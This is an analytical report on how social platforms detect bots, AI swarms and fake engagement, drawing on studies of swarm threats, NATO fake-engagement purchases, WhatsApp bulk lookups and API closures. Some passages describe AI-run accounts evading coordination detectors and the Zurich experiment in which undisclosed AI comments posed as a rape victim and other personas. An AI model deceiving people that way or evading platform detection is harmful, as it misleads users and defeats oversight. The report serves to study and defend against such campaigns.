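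Combining signals is the usual remedy. If two detectors each catch 90% of bots and wrongly flag 2% of people, and their mistakes are unrelated, then requiring both to agree would catch 16,200 of the 20,000 bots and wrongly flag only 392 people. But the mistakes usually are related. For example, a busy news aggregator looks suspicious on timing, links and meaning at once.

The harm from wrongly flagging a person as a bot depends on what the platform does next. A platform can use a weak detector to decide who gets an extra puzzle, but it needs a far more accurate one to decide who gets banned.

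### AI swarms

The campaigns planted in the Telegram data followed instructions, but many researchers worry more about AI agents that plan together and adapt. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep stable identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. Such agents would also adjust to people's reactions, need little human oversight and could work across several platforms.

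The warning applies directly to coordination detection, which relies on accounts being more alike than they would be by chance. Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents with different personas, local slang and irregular hours could look like unrelated people. They acknowledge that much of this is projection, and they do not report catching such a swarm or testing a detector on one.

There is some evidence that swarms would still leave traces. The Telegram test suggests that a shared goal can be detected from the meaning of posts, whatever their wording. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) reports that language-model agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control, so detectors could look for those same patterns. It also notes that not all coordination is manipulation.

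Some behaviours of AI agents in the wild have so far been easy to detect. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and looked for agents that secretly shared an operator. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one sign of this, such as duplicate posts or matching names. One operation posted an identical message 2,411 times under 136 names. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) applied a different set of signals to 174,458 AI agents and flagged 66.1% as puppets. A manual check of 200 flagged agents found that 94% of the flags were correct.

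The choice of signals explains at least part of the gap between 13.7% and 66.1%. Rapid-fire posting alone accounted for 98,504 of the agents in the second study, which is better evidence of automation than of a shared owner. Close timing between different agents, the classic sign of coordination, flagged only 27. Operators on a network meant for software also have little reason to hide, so these results show how agents behave when their operators take little care to avoid detection.

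A network security test provides contrary evidence. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) studied groups of AI agents that probe a computer service together, each making too few requests to look suspicious. The best detector caught every pattern it had learned from, with no false alarms, but did not reliably catch new ones. Although this test was not on social media, Hays and colleagues found the same weakness in Twitter classifiers. This weakness would matter more against a swarm that keeps changing its behaviour.

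Defenders cannot see inside a hostile swarm, so Schroeder and colleagues want them to build simulated swarms and test detectors on those. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did something similar by building a simulated Telegram in which an open AI model played 100 real channels, guided by each channel's past posts, and then adding campaign channels. Every detector failed, including one that compared the meanings of posts. It had found the same reworded campaign perfectly in real data but reached an AUC of about 0.6 in the simulation.

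The campaign no longer stood out in the simulation, mainly because the simulated honest channels all wrote like the same model and reacted to the same news, so they resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did. The campaign channels also published more cover posts than before, which would have hidden them a little better. Simulation may therefore be a poor way to measure detection until the simulated public is as varied as the real one.

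The failure could still foreshadow a real problem, because honest users' posts may grow more alike as more of them write with AI, which would make campaigns harder to pick out. The simulation exaggerates this effect because one model wrote for everybody. A channel that a campaign has persuaded also looks much like a member of the campaign from content alone. In the simulation, some honest channels that saw campaign posts began to repeat the claims in their own words, and a number of them then appeared among the detector's false positives.

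Language coverage is another gap. The Telegram test covered only English and Russian, and the text tools that Yang and Menczer tried worked mainly in English. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which focuses on Africa, recommends testing detectors separately for each language and dialect, with local speakers judging the idiom. It also proposes rating how swarm-like an operation is on a scale, since many campaigns will mix agents with people who edit and direct them.

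### What platforms can see

Unlike these researchers, platforms know which device and internet address each account uses, which phone number or email address it signed up with, and what other accounts did from the same place. A language model can give two accounts different personas, opinions and working hours, but it can't change which devices they run on, so they may still share a phone.

The companies reveal little about how they use this evidence. Bellutta and Carley quote a Twitter statement that its ranking factored in whether the same person had signed up for several accounts at once, and a Facebook report that automated systems blocked millions of fake accounts a day, often within minutes. The best public measurement is still the 2013 study of account sellers, in which Twitter used registration patterns to suspend nearly all the accounts they had for sale. No academic test on public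 posts comes close to that combination of scale and accuracy.

Published tests probably understate how well a platform can detect bots, partly because they use only accounts that the platform hadn't already removed, which are harder to detect than average. But a platform that can find fake accounts may not try hard to do so. Because platforms have mixed motives, Schroeder and colleagues propose that regulators require continuous monitoring for coordination, with public audits of how well it works. Hays and colleagues say that platforms may have reason to misstate how many bots they have, and that nobody outside can check.

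Outsiders have also lost access to much of the data they used to see. Twitter, now X, ended free API access for researchers in 2023, which is one reason so many of these tests rely on accounts from years ago.

Scams are even harder to study from outside the platform. The ChatGPT botnet was the only operation in these tests that resembled fraud, and researchers could examine it because it advertised in public. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could test their detectors because Telegram channels are open to anyone. Romance scammers do most of their work in private messages, where nobody can run the same test without the platform's help.

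## Tests run on live platforms

Outsiders can also test a platform's defences by breaking its rules on a small scale and recording what happens. A live test covers all of the company's defences, including those it keeps secret. But researchers usually have to keep their tests small and their content harmless, unlike the people who run real campaigns.

### One post on eight platforms

In the summer of 2024, a University of Notre Dame team that included some of the people behind the Mastodon experiment ran a very simple test with a bot that logged in to a platform's ordinary website and published a post made with AI. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which covered X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn, Reddit, Mastodon and Threads. On most of them the post was just the word "test".

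The bot succeeded on all eight platforms, and by the end of July none had flagged or removed a post. Several had rules against what it did. X forbids automation that bypasses its API, the Mastodon server requires users to disclose their use of generative AI, and TikTok requires a label on realistic AI-generated scenes.

Meta's platforms did the most to stop the bot. Facebook and Instagram each suspended its first three accounts as fakes and left the fourth alone. The Instagram suspensions also cut off the bot's access to Threads, which asked the fourth account for a phone number and then let the bot continue. TikTok showed the most CAPTCHAs. X and LinkedIn did little to stop the bot, and Reddit and Mastodon did the least. The Reddit result is almost no evidence of how well Reddit stops bots, because the bot posted in a forum that the researchers had created and broke no rule there.

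The audit tested each platform with only one account making one post. The researchers opened the accounts by hand, so the audit doesn't show that a bot can get through sign-up. The bot did not reply to, like or follow anyone, so there was little behaviour to detect. Radivojevic and colleagues also point out that the text of the post, "test", carries no sign of AI authorship.

Meta's suspensions may be the most useful result. A campaign that lost three of every four accounts would pay four times as much for each one that worked, raising the cost of Facebook phone codes from 8 to 32 cents per working account. But four attempts are far too few to establish a rate, and the researchers suspected that their own repeated test logins had led Meta to detect the accounts.

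### Buying fake engagement

The longest series of live tests comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga that NATO accredits but does not command. Its researchers publish harmless posts from their own fake accounts and pay commercial sellers to add fake likes, comments, views and shares. Four weeks later they count how much of this engagement remains, and they also track the accounts that delivered it. The sellers must evade the platforms' defences to earn their income, so they are more capable opponents than the Notre Dame bot.

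Bay and Fredheim (2019), in *Falling Behind*, bought 54,380 fake engagements for €300, and about four in five were still online after four weeks. A year later, Bay, Dek and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Manipulation 2020*, found that more than 98% of their purchases were still online. But 96% of those purchases were views, the cheapest product, which most platforms seemed never to remove. Excluding views, just over 80% remained online. The mix of purchases has changed with every edition, so the figures for each platform show the trend better than the totals.

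Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts ran the newest test between September and November 2025 (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). They bought about 99,000 engagements for 126 posts from ten sellers and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. For the first time, they included Bluesky, a smaller rival to X. The table shows how much fake engagement was still online after four weeks in each test, and how many of the delivering accounts the platforms had removed five weeks after the 2025 purchases. VKontakte is a Russian social network.

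| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 97% | 99% | 99% | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 92% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| TikTok | 100% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| VKontakte | – | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| X (Twitter) | 74% | 83% | 82% | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 97% | 92% | 90% | 79% | 56% | 55% |
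| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 100% | 55% |

Platforms now remove more of the fake engagement that sellers deliver. Until 2022, only Twitter and, in one year, TikTok removed much of it. Across the six platforms in both of the last two tests, the average share still online fell from 89% in 2024 to between 67% and 69% in 2025. The 2025 average is a range because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two different figures for TikTok.

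The platforms also removed more accounts, an average of 50% in 2025, up from 15% in the 2024 edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024). Much of the rise came from VKontakte, which went from 2% to 96%, but the other six platforms still averaged 43%.

Platforms often remove fake accounts but leave the engagement those accounts delivered. VKontakte removed almost every account that had delivered fake engagement but left 70% of the engagement. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. A scammer who buys likes to make a fake shop look popular can therefore keep them even if the accounts behind them disappear a week later.

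### How long fake accounts last

The NATO tests are one of the few public sources on how long accounts survive on real platforms, the L in the cost formula. In 2020 Bay and colleagues calculated half-lives, the time it takes a platform to remove half of the accounts that delivered engagement. The half-life was 41 days on Twitter, 147 on Facebook and 165 on Instagram. The average was 118 days, slightly down from 128 in 2019.

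The 2025 edition reports removal rates but not half-lives. If platforms remove accounts at a steady pace, those rates imply that the half-life is now about a week on VKontakte, 14 days on X, 49 days on Facebook, 98 days on Instagram and well over a year on TikTok.

In the cost formula, removing accounts after 30 days barely restrained a campaign, but removing them after one day hurt it badly. Outside VKontakte, accounts in these tests lasted much closer to 30 days than to one, and often longer than 30. These survival times probably overstate how long the average fake account lasts, because the researchers could only follow accounts that had survived long enough to deliver an order. When the NATO researchers tried to automate account creation for the 2025 edition, they succeeded on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately, before they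 could deliver anything.

### What the engagement costs

Fake engagement is still cheap. In 2024, €58 bought more than 24,000 engagements, and in 2025, €10 could buy 156,000 views on X. The researchers track the price of a basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views. In 2020 it cost €11.12 on YouTube, €10.44 on Twitter, €8.41 on Facebook, €2.73 on TikTok and €1.24 on Instagram. Prices have since moved closer together. By 2025, X was the most expensive platform and Bluesky the cheapest.

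A fake X account cost about 1 cent in 2025, less than on any other platform except Instagram, yet X had the most expensive basket. This is probably because X makes accounts easy to open but removes them quickly, so sellers need many accounts to fill an order. VKontakte accounts cost the most, at about 72 cents each.

Sellers have also become slower. *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023* (Fredheim, Bay and colleagues, 2023) reported that they delivered 89% of orders within a day in 2022. The share delivered within three days fell from about 96% in 2024 to 76.5% in 2025. Delay matters most to influence operations that want to push a story while it is in the news, and less to investment scams, whose adverts can run a few days later.

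Payments to the sellers could be a chokepoint, as they were for the spammers who depended on three banks. Fredheim and colleagues found in 2022 that Visa and Apple Pay still worked despite sanctions on Russia. In the 2025 test, Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined ten cryptocurrency payments to sellers and could fully trace only four. All four ended at deposit addresses on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, which could refuse the sellers' business much as the banks did. One Russian seller had received about $265,000 in 26 months.

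### Small tests and large campaigns

Platforms have long objected that the tests are too small to trigger their defences. Companies told Bay, Fredheim and colleagues (*Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022*, 2022) that they focus on content likely to do harm, and that their systems would have caught the same activity on a larger scale. The NATO researchers replied that real operators also spread their work over more accounts, messages and time. In 2024 Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk partly accepted the objection, concluding that most platforms had probably missed their test because it was small.

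In 2025, the researchers bought about four times as much engagement as in 2024, and platforms removed a much larger share of it. The platforms may have improved, or larger orders may be easier to notice, but the tests can't distinguish between these explanations. If size is the reason, a campaign with hundreds of thousands of fake accounts would lose an even larger share of them.

The sellers use the same accounts for many customers, and the researchers looked at what else those accounts promoted. Most of it was cryptocurrency scams and other commercial material, but in 2025 accounts on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok also boosted content praising China's military strength. A platform that missed a few hundred fake likes on a harmless post had therefore also missed accounts working for scammers and political clients. This makes the use of harmless posts less of a weakness than it seems for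 testing whether platforms detect such accounts. It doesn't show how the platforms would treat a harmful post, which users might report.

Reports from users seem to help only a little. In 2019, more than 95% of the accounts that Bay and Fredheim reported were still active three weeks later. In 2025, Facebook removed almost a quarter of the reported accounts within five days, the best result of any platform, and X removed 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake engagement on a sample of posts the researchers showed it, but left similar engagement on posts they had not mentioned. It could recognise the activity once someone pointed it out, so its routine detection had failed.

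The NATO tests also don't measure persuasion. Bought likes come from bots, and the researchers chose dull posts so that no real person would be misled. Fake engagement can make a post look popular and may lead a platform to show it to more people, but the tests don't measure whether that happens.

### Ads and automated posting

In the 2025 edition, the researchers came closer to reaching real people by buying ads on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. They used fake accounts, some of which were sold ready for advertising, and paid €130 for 206,234 views, or about €0.63 per thousand.

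That is far below the YouTube prices that Chen and colleagues used. At 63 euro cents, the state with $100,000 in the earlier example could buy more than 100 million ad views, even after friction had made ordinary posts expensive. The ads drew only 200 likes, so many of the views may have been brief or from uninterested people. Still, the test supports the idea that a campaign facing strict controls on posts would move to ads. YouTube took the longest to approve the ads.

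Adding fake comments to the ads was harder on some platforms than others. The ads on Instagram received more than three times as many comments as the researchers had ordered. About a quarter of the order arrived on X, a fifth on YouTube, less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. TikTok had been among the weakest platforms at removing fake engagement from ordinary posts, so a company's defences can differ a lot between its own products.

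The researchers also connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and image and video generators to their fake accounts. Once set up, the system wrote, illustrated and published posts on every platform in the test without further human work. It followed prompts that people had written in advance, so this was automated publishing, not an AI agent choosing its own actions. About two months after the experiment began, Bluesky removed all of the researchers' own posting accounts and X removed two of four, both citing inauthentic behaviour.

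Posts made with AI received fake engagement faster than human-made ones on X and Instagram, and more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that those three platforms are better at catching AI content. The test used few posts, so ordinary variation between sellers could also explain the pattern.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

A University of Zurich test avoided the NATO series' main limitation because its accounts talked to real people about real subjects, but it caused an outcry. The researchers used AI to write replies, without disclosing it, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

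The unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, citing the researchers, gives the number of accounts as 13, while Willison writes of dozens. The smaller figure might leave out accounts that Reddit had already removed, in which case Reddit caught more of them than the coverage suggests.

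The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but its moderators announced the experiment only in late April 2025, after it had ended. Their announcement included a description from the researchers. The accounts had claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that all the accounts named in the announcement had since been suspended.

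The low volume helps explain why the comments lasted so long. A thousand comments over four months is about eight a day, or less than one a day for each of the 13 accounts. A rate limit strict enough to stop them would stop ordinary members from commenting. The researchers also read every comment before it went up to check that it was harmless. The experiment shows that AI text with light human supervision can pass for months in a closely moderated forum. It doesn't show how a thousand such accounts would fare, or whether AI agents would do as well unsupervised.

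The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling members would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people. The moderators objected most to the manipulation of members without their consent, and noted that OpenAI had instead studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.

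The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it judged the risks minimal and held that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their value. Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, condemned the experiment on moral and legal grounds, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, and the company announced formal legal demands. Researchers will probably find it harder to get permission for tests in real conversations after this, which would leave tests with harmless posts and fake likes as the main evidence.

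### Looking up every number on WhatsApp

One very large live test involved WhatsApp's contact lookup. When someone installs WhatsApp and shares their address book, the app checks with WhatsApp's servers which of those phone numbers have accounts. It needs this lookup to show people which of their friends use WhatsApp. But without an effective rate limit, anyone can look up numbers they have no connection to.

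Between December 2024 and April 2025, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues, working from the University of Vienna, tested how well WhatsApp limited bulk account lookups (*Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, 2025). They compiled 63 billion plausible mobile numbers from 245 countries and checked them all for WhatsApp accounts, at more than 100 million an hour. About 3.5 billion had accounts. The researchers used one university server and five WhatsApp accounts and made no attempt to hide. The only block was a temporary ban after they made a mistake.

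Earlier researchers had warned about the problem. In 2012 one team checked 10 million numbers in under two and a half hours, and nearly a decade later another checked 50.5 million American numbers over 34 days. The Vienna team could have checked those 50.5 million in about half an hour.

The lookups also showed that about 57% of the accounts had a public profile picture and 29% had a public line of text about the owner, which sometimes gave their religion, politics or employer. A scammer could use such a list to skip dead numbers and pick out promising targets, and an influence operation could sort people by country or belief. Some accounts, including 2.3 million with Chinese numbers, belonged to people in places where WhatsApp was banned and exposure could be dangerous. The researchers also found the same encryption keys on different phones and numbers, which suggests faulty software or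 fraud and might help WhatsApp find fraudulent accounts.

Rate limits suit contact lookups much better than posting, because no ordinary user has a hundred million contacts. WhatsApp could therefore block mass lookups without honest users noticing. The researchers reported the weakness, worked with the company on a fix, and have since confirmed that the problem is resolved.

How much a fix like this protects people depends on how many numbers an attacker wants. If WhatsApp allowed each account 10,000 lookups a day, checking all 63 billion numbers within a month would take about 210,000 accounts, or roughly $214,000 in phone codes at the Cambridge average of $1.02. An attacker who wanted only half a million live numbers would need to check about 10 million, which would take about 33 accounts in the same time and cost about $34. The cap would end cheap copying of the whole directory, but a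 scam centre could still build a list long enough to keep its staff busy.

The fix also can't take back lists of phone numbers that people had already compiled. Gegenhuber and colleagues found that about half of the numbers in a 2021 Facebook data leak, which had been scraped years earlier, were still active on WhatsApp. They also found that about 4% of US accounts disappeared each month, compared with less than 1% of Belgian accounts, so a list of Belgian numbers would stay useful to scammers for years.

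## What happened after platforms closed APIs and tightened rate limits

Live tests show how well a platform's defences work at one moment, but rarely which defence was responsible. Researchers can sometimes find out by comparing activity before and after a policy change. Twitter started charging for its API in 2023, and Reddit did the same a few months later. X (Twitter's name since July 2023) rewrote its API rules again in 2026. WhatsApp and X have also capped how much people can forward, send or read.

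### Twitter's paywall

From 2006 and for most of Twitter's history, anyone could write software that read from it for free. Bastos (2025), in *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*, traces how this access made a fairly small company the most studied social network. Facebook gave its public feed only to a few media publishers. In January 2021 Twitter opened a programme that let academics search its full archive of public posts and, according to X's *Changelog*, raised their allowance from 500,000 posts to 10 million.

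In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced that it would end free access to its API. Musk argued that scammers and opinion manipulators were abusing it. By the end of the year, the entry price was $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, according to *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review.

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) come closest to a before-and-after test in *X under Musk's leadership*. They collected English-language posts containing very common words, such as "thing", in short random windows from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. After evening out the sampling, they had about 4.7 million posts from 3.1 million accounts. They used three methods to detect coordination, looking for accounts that used the same hashtags in the same order, reposted the same unusual posts, or were active at the same unusual times. They found between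 4,000 and 5,000 accounts with each method.

The coordinated accounts posted about as much after Musk's purchase of Twitter as before it, whichever method the researchers used, and their posts got no less attention. A random sample of 100 accounts from after the purchase had higher scores on Botometer, Indiana University's bot classifier, than a random 100 from before it. When the researchers instead sampled accounts in proportion to how much they posted, the difference was not statistically significant. From the two results, they inferred that active bots may have become more numerous without necessarily posting more in total.

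The sample contained both kinds of campaign. The largest groups of accounts that shared hashtags promoted football and World Cup betting, attaching Chinese hashtags to nonsensical English sentences. The largest groups that reposted together were campaigning about the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and some of those accounts may have belonged to real activists. Posts that tagged a cryptocurrency or a share were becoming rarer before the purchase and became more common after it. The accounts that posted them had higher bot scores than average, but a recovery in cryptocurrency prices in early 2023 may also have drawn in real enthusiasts.

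These findings don't isolate the effect of the paywall. The study compares the periods before and after Twitter's sale on 27 October 2022, more than three months before the company announced the paywall, and its data end about four months after the announcement. Some free access remained even then. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026), which analyses Botometer's records, shows that people were still running about 520 checks a day through the service in June 2023. The checks reached zero only in early July, after Hickey and colleagues had stopped collecting data.

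Most of Twitter's staff also left in the weeks after the sale, including many of the people who dealt with abuse. If the paywall removed some bots while the lack of staff let others in, the two effects could have cancelled out. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same lead author, gives the staff cuts as a likely reason for the rise in most types of bot. It compared the two months on either side of the sale. Scores for spam bots and fake followers rose, while scores for astroturf bots, which fake grassroots political support, fell among ordinary accounts. The researchers calculated every score after the sale, so they had none for accounts that Twitter had already removed. That would make bot activity before the sale look lower than it was. People leaving Twitter would also have raised the average score, even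 with no new bots.

The 2025 study's coordination measures appear to compare only accounts that posted both before and after the sale, so a botnet that had shut down completely would not count as a fall. The measures are also broad. Even at a strict cut-off, the one based on timing labelled 21% of the accounts with ten or more posts as coordinated, including the official account of the National Basketball Association. If many of the flagged accounts were real people, a moderate fall in fake ones would be hard to see. Hickey and colleagues claim no causal link between any policy and their results. Their data make it unlikely that Twitter had far fewer bots by June 2023, but can't show how many it would have had with free API access.

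### What a proper comparison needs

A better test would need a control group, meaning similar accounts that the change did not affect. Researchers can then subtract the control group's change from the affected group's, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (affected accounts after − before) − (control accounts after − before)

If affected accounts fall from 100 posts a week to 80 while control accounts fall from 100 to 95, the estimated effect is a drop of 15 posts a week, and the other 5 reflect something that happened to both groups.

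*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) examined a different measure, X's decision to show which country an account is based in. It compared accounts that had misstated their location with a control group, from four weeks before the change to four weeks after. Reposts by the accounts that had misstated their location fell by about 11% (margin of error 7% to 14%), and their original posts and replies also fell. The two groups had followed similar trends before the labels appeared, which makes it more likely that the labels caused the difference. The drop is small, and four weeks is too short to tell whether the operators gave up, adapted or moved elsewhere.

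The natural way to study the paywall's effect would have been to compare posts sent through the API with posts that people typed into Twitter's own app. Outsiders could no longer tell the two groups apart, because Twitter had stopped giving outside software the name of the program that sent each post. X's *Changelog* dates this change to 20 December 2022, about six weeks before the company announced the paywall.

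### Reddit's known bots

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge for API access, starting on 1 July. The platform has an unusual culture of openly declared bots, which convert units, moderate forums or answer in Shakespearean English. Users reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to them, and two websites have collected these votes. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) covers everything posted by the 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes, from Reddit's early years to 2025.

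The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before the announcement. Threads started by bots spiked just before 1 July 2023 and dropped almost to zero immediately afterwards. They partly recovered, then declined through 2024 and 2025.

The sudden drop is much easier to link to the API change than anything in the Twitter data, because it came within days of the deadline and affected accounts that Sun and colleagues knew to be automated. Part of the drop may still reflect the protests against the charges, in which some of the bots urged users to stop posting and voting. The API change does not explain at least the first year and a half of the long decline. That decline may be partly an artefact of the list, which probably under-represents recent bots because one of the two voting sites stopped in 2023 and a new bot needs time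 to collect ten votes.

When Sun and colleagues added back AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, the decline in bot comments disappeared. AutoModerator has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015 and is now about ten times as active as all the other bots combined. Much of the automation on Reddit had passed from volunteers to the company.

Sun and colleagues sorted the bots into 18 types, such as gaming, politics and moderation. No type disappeared, and the mix hardly changed as the total shrank. If the charge had mainly driven out hobbyists and spared bots with money behind them, the mix should have changed more. Some commercial bots did do well for a time. Those promoting adult content were very active at the end of 2023, months after the API change, when creators were advertising heavily through automated posts.

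The list provides little evidence about influence operations or scams. A covert bot that users call "bad" may delete its account before it receives ten votes, and a bot that passes for human gets no votes. The data also exclude private messages, which matter most for romance scams. Sun and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the decline as a fall in overall automation, and suggest that language models may have made some bots harder for users to recognise.

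### Declared bots lose access first

API closure affects permitted bots first, because their owners applied for access. X's *Developer Policy* requires these owners to describe the intended use in writing and label any bot account with what it is and who is responsible for it. An operator who automates the ordinary website, as the Notre Dame researchers did, is unaffected when X raises its API prices.

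The evidence from 2023 fits this account. New threads from Reddit's declared bots fell almost to zero overnight and Botometer shut down within months, while the coordinated accounts in the Twitter sample carried on as before. These findings are only loosely comparable because they come from different platforms and methods, and no study has followed covert bots through an API closure.

Some abusers did use the official API. In August 2025 X stopped free API users from liking posts and following accounts, citing platform manipulation and inauthentic engagement. Cubbins, a technology reporter, described the API as the easiest way to post spam replies cheaply and in bulk. Closing it should therefore stop the laziest spammers, who would otherwise have the lowest costs, but nobody has measured how many of them switch to another route.

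### X's rules in 2026

In just over three months, X made four changes that went further than the 2023 paywall, because three of them restricted particular kinds of behaviour as well as charging for access. The table draws mainly on the Japanese edition of X's changelog (*変更履歴*).

| Date in 2026 | Change | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | X revoked API access for apps that paid people to post | People posting without such an app |
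| 6 February | X launched pay-per-use pricing | Large companies on Enterprise contracts |
| 23 February | Software may reply to a post only if its author has mentioned or quoted the replying account | Enterprise customers, public-service apps and automated original posts |
| 20 April | X charges $0.015 for a post and $0.20 for one containing a link, and removed likes, follows and quote posts from ordinary plans | Enterprise customers |

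The January change concerned "InfoFi" (information finance) apps, which rewarded people with cryptocurrency for posting about a project. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blaming the apps for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". Bier predicted that users' experience would improve once the bots responded to the loss of payments.

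Two of the best-known reward schemes, Kaito's Yaps and Cookie DAO's Snaps, shut down immediately after the change, and related crypto tokens fell sharply, according to OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash*, a machine-written summary of news reports. An app that pays for posts presumably has to read them to work out what it owes, and X controls the official way to do that. API access therefore seems to have been a chokepoint for these companies, much as the banks were for spammers. X also knew whom to cut off because the companies operated openly, unlike hidden clients who buy likes from hidden sellers.

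X's switch to pay-per-use pricing made API access cheaper for small operators who had been paying for a plan. X previously sold flat-rate plans at $200 and $5,000, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026), written for a project that tracks companies' terms of service. At $0.015 a post, a customer has to publish more than 13,000 posts a month before the new system costs more than $200. Small operators who had used the old free tier, however, had to start paying after a one-off $10 voucher. By late November 2026, X offered no ordinary subscriptions.

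We can apply the cost formula to the April prices, using the same example account as before and a price of a tenth of a cent for AI text.

| How the campaign posts | Cost per view | Scam earning $0.01 a view | Views for a state's $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge per post | $0.0002 | Profitable | 460 million |
| Through X's API, no link | $0.001 | Profitable | 103 million |
| Through X's API, with a link | $0.0102 | Loses money | 10 million |

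A charge of 1.5 cents is 15 times the assumed cost of the text, and it cuts the state's views by more than three-quarters. The link charge should hit fraud harder than influence, because the scammer in this example needs people to click through to a fake shop or a chat, while the memes about Sanae Takaichi only had to be seen. With the link charge, a view also costs more than a view of a YouTube ad, so a scammer who stayed within X's rules would do better to buy advertising.

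The reply rule affects the audience side of the formula. A new account has almost no followers, and replying under a popular post is one of the few ways it can reach someone else's readers. Without replies, its views per post could fall from the assumed 20 to nearly zero, so the rule may matter more than any of the prices. According to Cubbins, Bier presented it as closing the front door, the first step in what he called "Operation Kill the bots".

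These effects apply only to operators who use the API, so the new rules' effectiveness depends largely on how well X catches browser automation. X was relatively good at removing fake accounts in the 2025 NATO test, which predated the rules.

Nobody outside X appears to have measured how the four changes affected spam, scams or influence operations. Bier gave no figures to support the prediction, and Cubbins predicted just after the rule took effect, before any results were in, that scripted replies would "completely fail". The effects of the four changes would be hard to separate because they came so close together, and X has also been purging accounts and introducing checks for live people. The next NATO test could offer a rough comparison with 2025 if the researchers buy similar engagement in similar amounts.

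X's rules also make research harder. The *Developer Policy* forbids using the API to calculate totals such as the number of posts per day. Researchers also need X's written permission to publish findings from its data about rule-breaking content or behaviour, so a study that used the official data to show that spam had survived the 2026 changes would need the company's consent.

### What outsiders can no longer see

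Closing an API also shuts out the outside researchers who check the platform's work. In 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that defends the right to study technology companies, surveyed 167 researchers about Twitter's paywall. According to CJR, they reported that more than 100 projects had been cancelled, paused or moved to other platforms. About half worried about legal action, especially after X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had documented hate speech on the platform. Researchers harmed by the paywall were probably more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of damage than of how common they were.

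The price alone excluded most academic work. At a cent per tweet, the 17 million posts that Hickey and colleagues originally collected would have cost $170,000. X charged half a cent per post read in its 2025 pay-per-use pilot. Ordinary customers can now read at most 3 million posts a month, whereas the academic programme had given approved researchers 10 million a month free.

The most important loss for the study of bots was Botometer. People used it to check 79,621 accounts in January 2023, its busiest month, and none by early July. Its classifications were often wrong, but it gave everyone a common measure. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) used it to separate bots from people when examining a series of measures that Twitter introduced in 2017, and reported lasting effects on both. Nobody can now run the same analysis on the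 2026 rules. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review, adds that researchers cannot reliably check any bot detector on X without recent data, and that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the data they already had.

Other losses were smaller but show how much ordinary research depended on the API. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes an experiment that used ads to encourage followers of misinformation accounts to follow health accounts instead. X removed follower lists from its cheaper plans in June 2023, so the researchers could not directly see who had followed whom, which they could previously have checked easily and for free. They also lost their planned way of checking that the accounts in the experiment were active.

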